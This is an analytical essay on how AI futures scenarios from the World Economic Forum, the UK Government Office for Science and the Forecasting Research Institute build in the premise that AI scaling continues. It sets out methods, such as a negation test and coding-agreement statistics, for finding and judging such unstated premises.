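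6. Trace borrowed figures to their source. A forecast of job losses may come from a model that assumed rapid scaling, in which case the scenario has an inherited premise that none of its own sentences reveal. Tracing is slow work and ends wherever a source has not published its method. It also misses storylines that authors borrowed without a citation.

7. Compare the main text with its summary, annexes and web page. This shows which readers learn of a premise and which do not, although it cannot show what officials heard in a briefing.

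8. Assign a level of disclosure to each claim that the negation test found necessary. A claim that the scenarios do not need gets no level, because its absence from the text does no harm.

### Two earlier studies of this kind

Researchers have examined scenario sets and AI policy texts in similar ways. In *How digital will the future be?*, Bugeau and Ligozat (2023) studied the role of digital technology in climate change scenarios. They chose 14 studies, the oldest from 2018, which contained 35 scenarios. Nine covered society as a whole, two covered energy in France, and three covered digital technology itself.

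For each scenario, they recorded general features, such as economic growth and the role of the state, and then the digital infrastructure, applications and technologies. They marked a technology as present only if the text named it. For example, they did not mark AI as present in a scenario with precision farming unless the text mentioned AI.

Digital technology was present in all 35 scenarios. Some restricted it, and one stopped new data centres from being built, but in the general studies a change in digital technology was always a consequence of something else, never the starting point for a scenario. Although the scenarios were about climate change, they rarely considered that extreme weather could damage digital networks.

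Bugeau and Ligozat found that digital technology was close to a shared minimum across scenarios, which became visible only when they compared scenarios from many publishers. Their sample limits how far this result extends. The three studies about digital technology were bound to include it, and the researchers chose the rest from work they already knew or found online, most of it about rich countries. Their rule of marking only what a text names makes the coding easy to check, but it also prevents them from detecting a premise that no text names.

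In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) closely interpreted one manifesto from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, the investor Marc Andreessen wants technology to advance faster, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) concentrates on harms that AI already does. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked the same questions of each text under four headings, one of which was whether the text depicts AI's development as inevitable or leaves room for people to shape it.

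They concluded that all three texts treat the future of AI as fixed unless people adopt the remedy each one recommends. But "disaster will follow unless governments act" is openly conditional, and nobody would call for action against something they thought inevitable. DAIR explicitly rejects the idea that AI must take a particular course, so the verdict on its text depends heavily on interpretation.

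Oldenburg and Papyshev also look at policy in the European Union and five countries, in a survey they describe as brief and selective. They come close to the scaling premise when they discuss a 2023 US executive order that used 10^26 operations as a threshold for regulation. They infer that the threshold rests on an assumption of a largely linear path, in which more compute means more capability and more danger. The negation test suggests a weaker assumption, because the threshold makes sense if compute is a rough guide to which models deserve attention, even if capability does not rise in proportion to it.

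Neither paper's section on methods reports whether two people, working separately, would have coded the texts in the same way.

### The World Economic Forum's four futures

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* is a good set on which to try the whole procedure, because AI progress is one of its two axes. That axis runs from incremental to exponential advancement, and the other runs from limited to widespread readiness among workers. The scenarios end in 2030. The Forum published the set on 7 January 2026, partly to help business leaders "stress-test assumptions", and drew on workshops with chief strategy officers and other experts.

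| Scenario | AI advancement | Workers ready? | What AI does in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercharged Progress | Exponential | Yes | Workers oversee hundreds of "digital employees", and AGI is much closer |
| The Age of Displacement | Exponential | No | Technology does more than half of all work tasks, and nearly 90% in the most exposed sectors |
| Co-Pilot Economy | Incremental | Yes | Tools cut the time for certain tasks by up to 80%, while people keep making the decisions |
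| Stalled Progress | Incremental | No | Firms automate routine tasks, and only a few leading companies have agents running whole processes |

(Agents are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision.)

The only measure of AI capability in the set is MMMU, a test that combines text and images across many subjects. The World Economic Forum used arrows to show the direction of change in each scenario and gave no scores for 2030. When it wrote the scenarios, the five best models averaged 84.2, only 15.8 points below a perfect score, so this test could hardly distinguish exponential from incremental progress.

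Stalled Progress is the scenario with the least capable AI, but even there "AI continues to improve, but capability breakthroughs are rare and costly". Its AI is therefore more capable than that of January 2026, though nobody can tell by how much. If AI had stopped improving on the day of publication, firms could still have automated routine tasks with the tools they had, and those tools would still have been unreliable in the ways the scenario describes. The sentence about continued improvement would be false, but the rest of the story hardly depends on that improvement.

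The slowdown also comes early in both scenarios, so neither relies on several more years of rapid growth. In Co-Pilot Economy, an "AI bubble" bursts in the mid-2020s and funding for the most ambitious AI companies dries up. In Stalled Progress, AI companies' valuations fall at about the same time.

The two fast scenarios are less clear about causes. In Supercharged Progress, heavy investment in compute and data infrastructure accompanies the breakthroughs, and competition from open-source models makes agents cheap. The World Economic Forum does not explain what produces the breakthroughs. In The Age of Displacement, data centres need more power than the grid can supply, yet AI advances at "breakneck speed". Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on training, so the shortage might well have slowed that advance, but the scenario treats it only as a strain on energy supplies and the environment.

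The negation test gives these results for the six claims:

| Claim | Do the fast scenarios need it? | Do the slow scenarios need it? | Level of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, power, chips and data can keep growing | Yes, at least to run so many agents | No | Varied, since compute becomes costly in Stalled Progress |
| Someone keeps paying | Yes | No | Varied, since funding dries up in Co-Pilot Economy |
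| Prediction error keeps falling as the scaling law predicts | No, because reinforcement learning could bring the gains | No | – |
| Lower error yields new abilities | Only in the broader form that compute brings abilities by some route | No | Varied, since returns diminish in Stalled Progress |
| Those abilities carry over to real work | Yes | Partly, since AI displaces some workers in both | Varied, through both axes |
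| Language models remain the leading approach | No | No | – |

The World Economic Forum varied the premise that scaling continues, though it never used the word "scaling" for it. Each claim the fast scenarios need is missing or weaker in at least one slow scenario, so the set does well on the central question. A business leader who reads all four scenarios will read about one future in which investment collapses and another in which existing models reach their limits.

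The word "exponential" is undefined, and many readers will take it to mean unusually fast. But METR's estimate of the length of software tasks that AI can complete had been growing exponentially for years. On that measure, the fast scenarios continue the existing trend, while the slow ones require growth to fall below it. A reader who takes "incremental" to mean business as usual will misjudge how likely the slow scenarios are.

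Co-Pilot Economy borrows its 80% time saving from a 2025 study by Anthropic of conversations with its own models. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but the study describes AI that already existed, so a slow scenario can use the figure without assuming further progress. In Supercharged Progress, total spending on AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2030 passes $1.3 trillion, a figure from the bank UBS. At Josh You's estimate of current spending, roughly $1 trillion a year, the world would pass that total in about 16 months. A coder should check the UBS source to see whether the figure is a six-year total or the spending in a single year. Either way, it does little to distinguish the fastest scenario from the others.

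The white paper has endnotes but no annex, so it is more useful to compare the full text with its summaries. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026), a short web article about the set, includes the burst bubble. The white paper's executive summary mentions only that the hype of the 2020s has passed. Neither mentions the limits of existing models, which help to explain Stalled Progress in the full text. An executive who reads only a summary learns that progress might be slow but gets much less help recognising the early signs.

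The clearest unstated premise is in the World Economic Forum's advice. Its white paper offers nine "no-regret" strategies that should help a business in any of the four futures, and one is to invest in "human-AI collaboration and agentic workflows". In Stalled Progress, though, agents that run whole processes take off at only a few companies, and overcommitment to AI is among the main risks. A firm that had reorganised its work around agents could regret it. The strategy is no-regret only if agents become reliable enough to repay the investment even in the worst case, which the white paper does not state. Another of the nine strategies is to start with small, low-risk experiments, however, and a firm that followed both would not lose much.

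### False positives, charity and agreement

The procedure can also find premises that are not worth reporting. Every scenario for 2030 depends on there being no nuclear war before then, and no author should have to list such premises. Plumer discusses an argument, based on brain scans of twins, that brain damage causes schizophrenia. He says the argument does not need to assume that no visitors from space have been shrinking patients' brains with a ray gun, because that possibility has too little to do with the argument's concerns. For scenarios, a workable rule is to report a premise only if informed people took the alternative seriously at the time of writing. Continued scaling easily meets this test, since newspapers were announcing an end to scaling in late 2024.

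There is no agreed way to distinguish a missing premise from an assumption in some looser sense. Trudy Govier wrote in *The Problem of Missing Premises* that nobody had answered the question of how to do so.

A reader can also easily attribute too strong a claim to an author. Hitchcock gives the example of an argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. A hostile reader could supply the premise that anything no more dangerous than a legal activity should be legal, then object that driving without a seat belt is no more dangerous than hang-gliding. A fair reader would limit the premise to recreational drugs. Likewise, a scenario for 2030 may need scaling to continue only until 2030, and a critic who accuses its author of believing in endless scaling is attacking a claim the author did not make.

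The opposite error is to make the claim too weak. Ennis argued that no particular assumption is strictly necessary, because a narrower one will always do. "Mike is a dog, so Mike is an animal" might rest on the premise that all dogs are animals, or only that all dogs with names beginning with M are. Plumer replies that nothing in the argument makes Mike's name relevant, so the general premise is the right one. Burke points out that the weakest possible addition is always "if the stated premises are true, so is the conclusion", which merely repeats the argument. A coder should therefore look for the weakest claim that evidence could still disprove, such as "developers can keep increasing compute until 2030" rather than "whatever this scenario requires will happen".

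Charity helps with borderline cases. Govier, followed by Plumer, presumes that people who appear to be offering good reasons are trying to do so, unless the context suggests otherwise. But a charitable coder may repair a scenario with ideas its author never had. *Enthymemes* (2010), which follows earlier work by Paglieri and Woods, plays down charity and emphasises parsimony when filling in what is missing. In the fast scenarios from the World Economic Forum, a charitable coder might assume a new kind of chip that makes large investments unnecessary, while a parsimonious coder would add nothing and record that the scenarios need the investment.

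Hitchcock has a more basic objection to the search for missing premises. He argues that people reasoning to themselves are not aware of leaving anything out, and usually have not. They are following a pattern of inference, such as "AI has improved every year, so it will be much better by 2030". On this view, the useful question is whether the pattern is reliable. The objection counts against any claim to know what an author was thinking, and it makes interviews with authors weaker evidence than they might seem. The negation test still works, because a pattern of inference can fail in the same circumstances that would make a premise false.

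Plumer has some evidence on whether different people would get the same results. Between 1991 and 1996, the organisation that runs the law school test tried out 288 questions about assumptions, most of which asked for a necessary one. It rejected 6% of them for statistical reasons, such as failing to separate strong candidates from weak ones, and 18% after reviewing their content. For three other types of reasoning question, the figures were 5% to 8% and 18% to 24%. Another 16% of the assumption questions were statistically marginal, slightly more than for the other types. People can apparently identify necessary assumptions about as consistently as they can do other kinds of reasoning. But Plumer worked for the organisation. Also, the test's candidates choose from five answers about a short paragraph, so coders who must find an assumption in a long report will probably agree less often.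 Giving them the six claims in advance makes their task more like the test.

Two coders should work separately before they compare answers. Simple agreement can mislead, because two people who answer "needed" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each answer. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

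Suppose two coders apply the negation test to six claims in four scenarios, giving 24 answers each. They agree on 20, or 83%. Each answers "needed" 18 times, so by chance they would both say "needed" in 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of cases and both say "not needed" in 0.25 × 0.25, or 6%. Chance agreement is therefore about 62.5%, and kappa is (0.833 − 0.625) / 0.375, or 0.56. The coders achieved only a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance, a much weaker result than the raw 83%.

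The two coders differ on four answers. If one thinks better algorithms could replace extra compute and the other does not, they disagree about AI and not about the text. They should report both answers, because planners need to know that the scenario's dependence on compute is in dispute, and an average would hide this.

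## A premise placed in the background: the UK government's scenarios of 2023 and 2026

The World Economic Forum varied AI progress without using the word "scaling". In its first scenario set, from 2023, GO-Science discussed scaling laws openly. It judged that AI models were almost certain to keep improving and made this improvement part of the background of all five scenarios. Its second set, from June 2026, varied progress, but only from 2028 onwards. GO-Science published its method both times, so a reader can trace the premise from the evidence to the findings.

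### Five uncertainties and five scenarios

GO-Science wrote the first set quickly, for the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted in November 2023. The set shares its evidence with a companion paper on the risks of advanced AI, which the Government Office for Science researched between April and September of that year, when GPT-4 was the leading model. The team started from 27 uncertain factors and clustered them into five critical uncertainties:

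- capability, or what AI systems can do and how fast that grows
- ownership, access and constraints, which covers who controls AI, who can use it, and whether chips and data are scarce
- safety
- the level and distribution of use
- the geopolitical context

Two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty give 32 combinations, which the team and its experts cut to 13 and then to the final five. GO-Science scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis.

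| Scenario | Capability score | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | Open-source agents carry out long, complex tasks, sometimes with harmful side effects |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | Narrow but capable systems automate office work and some physical work |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | Many moderately capable systems produce text, video and cloned voices that pass as human |
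| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 | One company sells a system that it calls AGI |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | Systems still make factual mistakes and usually need close supervision |

The scenarios vary AI capability on an axis from 1 to 5, but even the low end represents gradual improvement in systems that respond to requests under human oversight.

### Drivers "with more certainty"

The evidence chapter begins with four "drivers of change with more certainty", before turning to the critical uncertainties. GO-Science expected the most advanced models to keep getting more capable over the next few years, a few companies to stay at or near the front, AI to worsen existing harms such as disinformation, and more online services to use machine learning. It said that not every narrative mentions these drivers, but that readers can assume they are "to some extent, present in the background of all five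 of our scenarios".

GO-Science explained the first driver by citing scaling laws. More compute and data had produced more capable models, and industry experts suggested that the next generation would use about ten times as much compute. GO-Science therefore thought some improvement looked certain. It acknowledged that some experts feared shortages of compute or data, or an end to scaling laws, but reported that this was not expected to be an immediate concern.

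This was good evidence for the next generation of models. The people consulted included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, who were in a position to know what AI companies were about to train, although those companies also benefit when governments expect AI to improve. OpenAI later released a model of about the predicted size, GPT-4.5. But if compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes only about 20 months, so the evidence covered the period to about the middle of 2025, while the scenarios ran to 2030. "Over the next few years" was a careful phrase, but all five scenarios depend on this driver, so it would have to last until 2030.

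On the levels of disclosure, the premise is stated in the main text as an assumption, but it is easy to miss. The executive summary repeats the driver about a few companies staying in front but omits the one about scaling. The narratives chapter refers readers back to "Chapter 3" for the more certain drivers, but in the web version chapter 3 covers method and the drivers are in chapter 4.

### Does "AI Disappoints" escape?

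In AI Disappoints, AI has improved somewhat by 2030, but more slowly than many people expected. Several well-known products are delayed in 2025 because they are inaccurate, investors withdraw, and many start-ups fail. Money moves to fusion energy and quantum computing. GO-Science asks whether slower development might reduce investment and slow development further. Epoch AI later described the same circular dependence in the opposite direction.

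Almost all of AI Disappoints could still have happened if scaling had stopped in the autumn of 2023. GPT-4 already made factual mistakes and needed supervision. Experimental agents built on it, such as Auto-GPT, could already attempt a chain of tasks, though they often got stuck in a loop. The semi-autonomous agents that some firms use in the scenario would need better engineering but perhaps no larger model. In practice, then, the scenario does not depend on the premise, even though GO-Science placed the driver behind it too. The set included a low level of AI capability, so an official in 2023 could have used this scenario to test a plan that relied on better AI. GO-Science pointed out that a government hoping for higher productivity might then need to concentrate on removing barriers to adoption, such as a lack of skills.

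In AI Disappoints, developers struggle with accuracy and a shortage of good data, but demand for compute keeps rising slowly, so the scenario does not examine an end to scaling. Experts at the project's workshops had associated low capability with scaling laws running out. They thought such a world would fit best with open access, because open-source developers would catch up with the large companies. None of the five scenarios combines the lowest capability score with a high score for open access. AI Disappoints scores 1 for access, the end of the scale where large companies keep control, although its narrative gives open-source developers room to catch up.

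Thirty-two members of the public who discussed the scenarios in workshops preferred this one, because society and jobs were still there. They disagreed about whether it was plausible. Some found it realistic because earlier technologies had also been overhyped.

By early 2026, it was hard to take seriously AI Disappoints, the scenario in which AI struggles with several steps of reasoning. GO-Science did not publish the set until April 2025, when reasoning models had already been available for months. Less than a year later, METR estimated that AI had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people 12 hours. The other four scenarios all required AI much more capable than that of 2023.

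### Compute shortages as a question of ownership

GO-Science knew of several reasons why scaling might stop. It reported that chips were short, that high-quality language data might run out as early as 2026, and that nobody knew whether the growth in compute was sustainable. It put this evidence under ownership and access, where the axis ran between these two ends:

| Controlled access | Open access |
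|---|---|
| Mainly large technology companies | More start-ups and open-source developers |
| Higher compute requirements | Lower compute requirements |
| Constrained supply of data, chips and algorithms | Unconstrained supply of data, chips and algorithms |

The grouping makes sense for asking who can afford to build advanced AI, since only rich companies can buy chips when chips are scarce. But it obscures whether a shortage would stop even those companies from building something better. The experts in the workshops thought controlled access fitted best with *higher* capability, because they expected more compute to keep producing more capable models. This put constrained supply at the end of the axis they associated with faster progress.

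In two of the narratives, a shortage changes the direction of AI development but does not prevent large gains. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, a chip shortage leads open-source researchers to build systems that need less compute, and these bring the breakthrough of the late 2020s. The scenario depends much more on better methods than on larger training runs, although it scores 5 for access, which is supposed to mean that chips are plentiful. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, a lack of data-centre capacity helps push companies towards narrower systems, which turn out to be good at replacing workers.

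Advanced AI on a Knife Edge comes closest to questioning the premise directly, but it first mentions doubts about scaling at the point where it resolves them. In its timeline, a new architecture in 2025 "allays concerns that scaling laws are reaching their limit".

In its workshops with the public, GO-Science treated constraints separately from ownership. It described constraints as things that could slow AI development, including regulation and limited access to data and powerful computers. Three years later it made a similar change to the scenarios themselves.

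### Constraints move to the capability axis

For the 2026 set, GO-Science kept its method but made changes in response to peer reviewers' comments. It moved constraints from the ownership axis to the capability axis, because they are more directly connected to capability. It also separated job losses from adoption, since firms can use AI widely without dismissing many people. The six critical uncertainties are now capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation.

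The capability axis now covers whether compute, data or algorithms will hold progress back, so a shortage can lower a scenario's capability score. The five scenarios follow three trajectories, which GO-Science defines by comparison with current trends.

| Trajectory | AI in 2030 | Scenarios | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | 1 |
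| Progress continues | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | 3 |
| Progress takes off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | 5 |

The causes are much clearer than in the World Economic Forum's set. Where progress continues, it comes from scaling existing designs, from more efficient algorithms and from better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or divide up a task. Take-Off adds AI that automates AI research. In Slow Burn, developers run into limits in compute, current designs and data for specialised work. In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts the supply of chips.

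The 2026 set improves on the 2023 set, which had only one scenario with a capability score of 1. GO-Science gave Open Frontier a lower score than the 3 its predecessor, AI "Wild West", received, so that it would represent a slowdown. Officials can now compare a slowdown that causes little disruption with one in which cheap, widely available models cause a lot.

### How slow the slow scenarios are

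GO-Science notes that scores on the new axes are relative to the present and to the time available, so a score of 1 means something different in 2026 than it did in 2023. Even a score of 1 for capability describes AI in 2030 that is "substantially more capable" than the systems of 2026. In both slow scenarios, AI outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity by 2030 and writes nearly all code. It is as good as a competent human assistant at well-defined tasks and can learn a little while in use.

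Both slow scenarios also date the slowdown to after 2028, though they give different causes for it. If that means the end of the year, AI developers have another two and a half years of rapid progress from the date of publication. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports, the largest training runs would grow more than 50-fold in that time. None of the five scenarios covers a slowdown as early as 2027.

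Suppose a department signs a five-year contract in 2027 for software that depends on AI agents becoming much more reliable by the end of 2028. In the Slow Burn scenario, the contract might fail because firms and the public are reluctant to give AI much autonomy, but not because the models stopped improving before the software was ready.

The slowdown's late date is odd, because AI seems likely to reach the capabilities described in the slow scenarios before then. In an annex, GO-Science says systems on the slow trajectory complete tasks, in fields such as software, that would take an experienced person days. On the middle trajectory, the tasks could take a month or longer. It also reports that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months. Starting from METR's 12 hours in February 2026, that rate would give about 350 hours, or two months of full-time work, by the end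 of 2028. AI would have passed the slow trajectory's description, and reached the middle one's, before the slowdown began. Seven months is also a cautious figure, since METR's estimates for the two years before publication imply a doubling about every three months.

The comparison is rough because METR's figure is based on a 50% success rate, and GO-Science may have had more dependable work in mind. Still, an official who wanted to test an earlier stall could probably move the slowdown in Slow Burn to 2026 or 2027 and keep most of the story. Job losses would still fall mainly on junior staff doing routine work, and AI would still add little to economic growth. The official would have to weaken the claims that AI is more reliable than in 2026.

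The slow scenarios may also become outdated, as AI Disappoints did. In both, AI is still limited at producing novel insights in 2030. Three months after publication, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had helped to prove new results about prime numbers. Mathematics is only one field, but by the autumn AI had already passed part of the minimum capability level that was "substantially" above current AI in June.

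### A finding that the axis guarantees

The first key finding of the 2026 set is "AI capabilities will continue to increase". GO-Science says its findings come from research, expert consultation and analysis of the scenarios, and describes them as themes that recur across most or all futures.

This theme had to recur, because GO-Science had defined the lowest point on the axis as AI substantially better than today's. Similarly, the ferry company's planners could have reported that the island's population grows in all four of their scenarios. That would have been true, but the board would have learned nothing new about the population.

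The evidence supports part of the finding. AI had improved very quickly up to early 2026, investment was rising, and companies were planning some of the largest infrastructure projects in history, which are all good reasons to expect better AI in 2027. GO-Science adds that even after a slowdown, developers could find new ways to build existing models into products. This separate argument holds even if scaling fails, but it supports a weaker claim, that AI products will become more useful.

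The same evidence is also consistent with an earlier slowdown. In the annex on critical uncertainties, GO-Science reports that much of the recent progress may be due to growth in compute and could slow along with it. Public text written by people may run out before 2030. Training may also take longer, which would delay investors' returns and discourage further spending. GO-Science chose both the height of the floor and the 2028 date, and the annex doesn't explain why a slowdown would come only after then.

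This annex also contains the clearest statement of the scaling premise. For the scenarios with more adoption and more job losses, GO-Science assumes that investment in compute accelerates worldwide, that the total computing power of AI chips keeps growing exponentially, and that training keeps becoming more efficient. It calls these assumptions highly uncertain and recommends further modelling. Several of the five narratives describe compute shortages that limit the use of AI, but none lists these assumptions.

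The different parts of the premise therefore have different levels of disclosure:

| What the scenarios take for granted | Where GO-Science discloses it |
|---|---|
| AI in 2030 is substantially better than in June 2026 | Main text, in the note to the axes and as a finding |
| Progress stays rapid until 2028 | Nowhere as an assumption, though both slow scenarios include it as an event |
| Progress stays rapid from 2028 to 2030 | Varied |
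| Investment and chip supply support very wide use of AI | Annex |

### The authors' caveats and the case for their choices

GO-Science acknowledged that it had produced its 2023 scenarios quickly, might have missed evidence, and expected parts of them to become outdated. In 2026, it warned that METR's figures come from structured tasks whose results are easy to check, and that the more advanced scenarios do not simply extend any one trend. It had generally assumed that more capable AI would lead to more adoption, and acknowledged that this might be wrong. It also thought that compute, data and energy might be a major constraint on supporting widespread use of AI in many futures, but did not say whether the same shortage would hold back the next generation of models.

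There is a strong case for the high floor. The 2026 set looks only four years ahead, and much of the money and equipment for the next models was already committed. When GO-Science replaced AI Disappoints with Slow Burn, it explained that AI was unlikely to "conclusively disappoint", even if the highest capabilities took longer to arrive. Civil servants also have limited time for workshops and may ignore a scenario that already looks out of date. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Three Big Ideas #63* praises the 2026 set for the differences between its scenarios but adds that scenarios should reflect plausible outcomes. By that standard, a scenario in which AI stopped improving in June 2026 would have been hard to defend, and so far progress has continued.

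A government may also need less help preparing for a future that resembles the present. This is truer of AI's dangers than of its benefits, because officials already know what today's systems can do. GO-Science expects AI to become the main source of the UK's productivity growth, and a budget that counts on this growth could be in trouble if AI stalled early. The Slow Burn scenario partly tests such a budget, since AI adds little to growth there, but a stall in 2027 would give the Treasury less time to adjust. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, does include a stall among its scenarios, which suggests that implausibility alone does not explain why the UK scenarios lack one.

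Both sets include an exercise on shocks that could test the premise without another scenario. In it, officials ask, "Things we expect to continue, but what if they do not?" Both sets give the example of large technology companies staying at or close to the front of AI development, which was the second of the more certain drivers in 2023. An official could apply the question to the first driver and ask what would happen if models stopped improving, but neither set suggests this.

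### The health department's three scenarios

The 2026 set includes a case study of its use by the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), which wanted to test its strategies for the health and care system. DHSC kept the structure of critical uncertainties but, as GO-Science reports, "treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption rather than a variable". It chose the scenarios Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended each further into the future, and checked them in interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector.

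DHSC explained why all three of its scenarios included advanced AI. It thought the strategic question for health and social care was how the UK would deploy, govern and benefit from such AI, not whether it would exist. Including advanced AI in every scenario made them useful for examining the pressures it would put on the system.

This is a reasonable choice for a study of those pressures, because a health service has little influence over the pace of AI research but can decide which systems to buy and who checks their work. Three scenarios are also easier to discuss in an interview than five. The case study states DHSC's assumption openly, so readers should not mistake it for a result.

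The choice removed more than slow progress, though, because a scenario's scores come as a package.

| Scenario | Used by DHSC? | Capability | Distribution and access | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | No | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | No | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | Yes | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Transformation Economy | Yes | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Take-Off | Yes | 5 | 2 | 4 |

DHSC still listed adoption among its uncertainties, but adoption scores only 4 or 5 in the three scenarios it kept. It left out Slow Burn, in which public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare, and Open Frontier, in which cultural expectations have a similar effect. Unless DHSC restored this resistance when it adapted the three scenarios, it could not test how a plan would fare if patients or staff refused to use capable systems.

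Leaving out Open Frontier also affects what DHSC could learn about suppliers. DHSC asked whether the UK should build or buy its AI, and whether adoption would tie the health service to particular platforms. In Open Frontier, businesses can adapt cheap open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The UK depends less on American companies but faces new risks from Chinese ones. In the scenarios that DHSC kept, the leading systems all come from the United States.

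DHSC's three scenarios would be a hard test of a plan to train fewer radiologists because AI will read most scans. Officials would have to consider who is responsible for mistakes, whether the supplier could raise its prices, and what would happen if another country cut off access to the AI. But they could not use the scenarios to find out whether the NHS would have enough radiologists if the AI never became good enough to replace them.

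## Slow scenarios that may still assume large gains: think tanks and expert surveys

In the slowest of GO-Science's 2026 scenarios, AI in 2030 is still well ahead of the systems of June 2026. Other organisations publish futures labelled "slow", "stall" or "plateau", but a planner can't tell from the label alone how capable the AI in them is. One large expert survey had a "slow progress" option that included household robots able to unload a dishwasher.

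### The expert panel's "slow progress"

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025. The panel's 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). They answer a new set of questions every month and explain their reasoning in writing. The institute also asks the same questions of members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments.

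In the first round, the panel read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most domains, and in the moderate one it is an effective collaborator. In the slow scenario, it is "a capable assisting technology for humans" that can do the following:

- handle about half of freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours
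- write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student
- resolve most customer complaints
- match a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks of up to an hour
- make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional human help

AI still rarely solves hard problems in a new way, and the novels it writes need heavy rewriting. The descriptions cover what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if AI can do the task about as reliably as a professional and for no more than the professional's pay.

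Murphy and colleagues reported in their summary that the average expert gave a 28% chance that progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels" and a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. A busy reader would take the 28% as the chance that AI more or less stops improving.

For software, at least, the slow scenario required much more than that. By METR's estimates, AI in the summer of 2025, when the panel answered, succeeded at about half of the software tasks that take a person two hours, so eight hours was roughly a fourfold improvement. AI passed eight hours within months, but a 50% success rate is a lenient standard for professional work. At an 80% success rate, METR's figure was just over three hours in May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert expected that figure to reach eight hours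 by 2030.

### The missing option

Four days after the report came out, Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that respondents could not choose less progress than the slow scenario. Bouchard thought the lowest option should have been a scenario where AI stagnates or improves only modestly until 2031.

For example, suppose a respondent assigns a 10% probability to AI barely improving, 20% to the slow scenario as written, 45% to the moderate one and 25% to the rapid one.

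| Outcome | Four options | Three options | Three options, if the choices also sway her |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI barely improves | 10% | Not offered | Not offered |
| Slow, as described | 20% | 30% | 22% |
| Moderate | 45% | 45% | 50% |
| Rapid | 25% | 25% | 28% |

With three options, she adds the missing 10% to "slow", the closest match, and leaves the other two figures unchanged. Her figure for the slow scenario is now 1.5 times her real estimate, and the results don't show her doubts about whether there will be any progress.

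The last column adds anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards the options in a question. The respondent may assume that the survey's designers chose a sensible range, with the moderate scenario in the middle, and adjust her views to fit. In that case the survey also overstates her belief in rapid progress.

The first effect follows from the survey's design, but nobody can measure the second from the published answers. To measure it, the institute would have to offer a fourth option to a random half of the panel and compare the two halves' answers. Without that comparison, the average probability that the experts assign to a near-halt could be anything from almost zero to most of the 28%.

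### The institute's replies and changes

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the question in the comments below Bouchard's post. Murphy said that the question asked which scenario matched reality best, so a world with even less progress would count as slow. Murphy added that more options would have made the survey longer and the answers more careless, and that other questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Murphy agreed that the report should have included the words "best matching" when presenting the results, and said the panel would also test how wording affects answers.

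Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, added that most of the abilities in the slow scenario seemed close to what AI could already do in 2025. Murphy mentioned people who thought the scenario had already come true, which another commenter found hard to believe. Bouchard, however, exaggerated in calling the scenario "either nearly AGI or AGI outright", since the AI in it struggles with novels and rarely has a useful new idea. When readers disagree this much about the same paragraph, the answers mix forecasts of 2030 with opinions about 2025. An option worded as "no significant improvement since 2025" would have avoided some of the confusion by fixing the starting point.

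A second criticism led to a clearer correction. The institute had asked experts what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. These answers can differ. An expert might see a 70% chance that progress will be plainly slow, in which case 90% of the panel would say so, and a 30% chance that it won't be, in which case 10% would. The most likely share is then 90% and the average share is 66%, and neither matches the expert's 70% probability.

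The institute changed its wording within a month of publication, according to an update in the comments on its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the new version, in which the average expert expects 28% of panellists to choose the slow scenario.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) still used the lowest option. Its panel estimated various dangers first under slow progress and then under rapid progress. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% in the slow case and 10% in the rapid one. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the forecasts for 2031 were $46 billion in the slow case and $70 billion in the rapid one. Forecast losses more than double even in the slow case, and the survey cannot show how much of that rise would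 remain if AI stopped improving.

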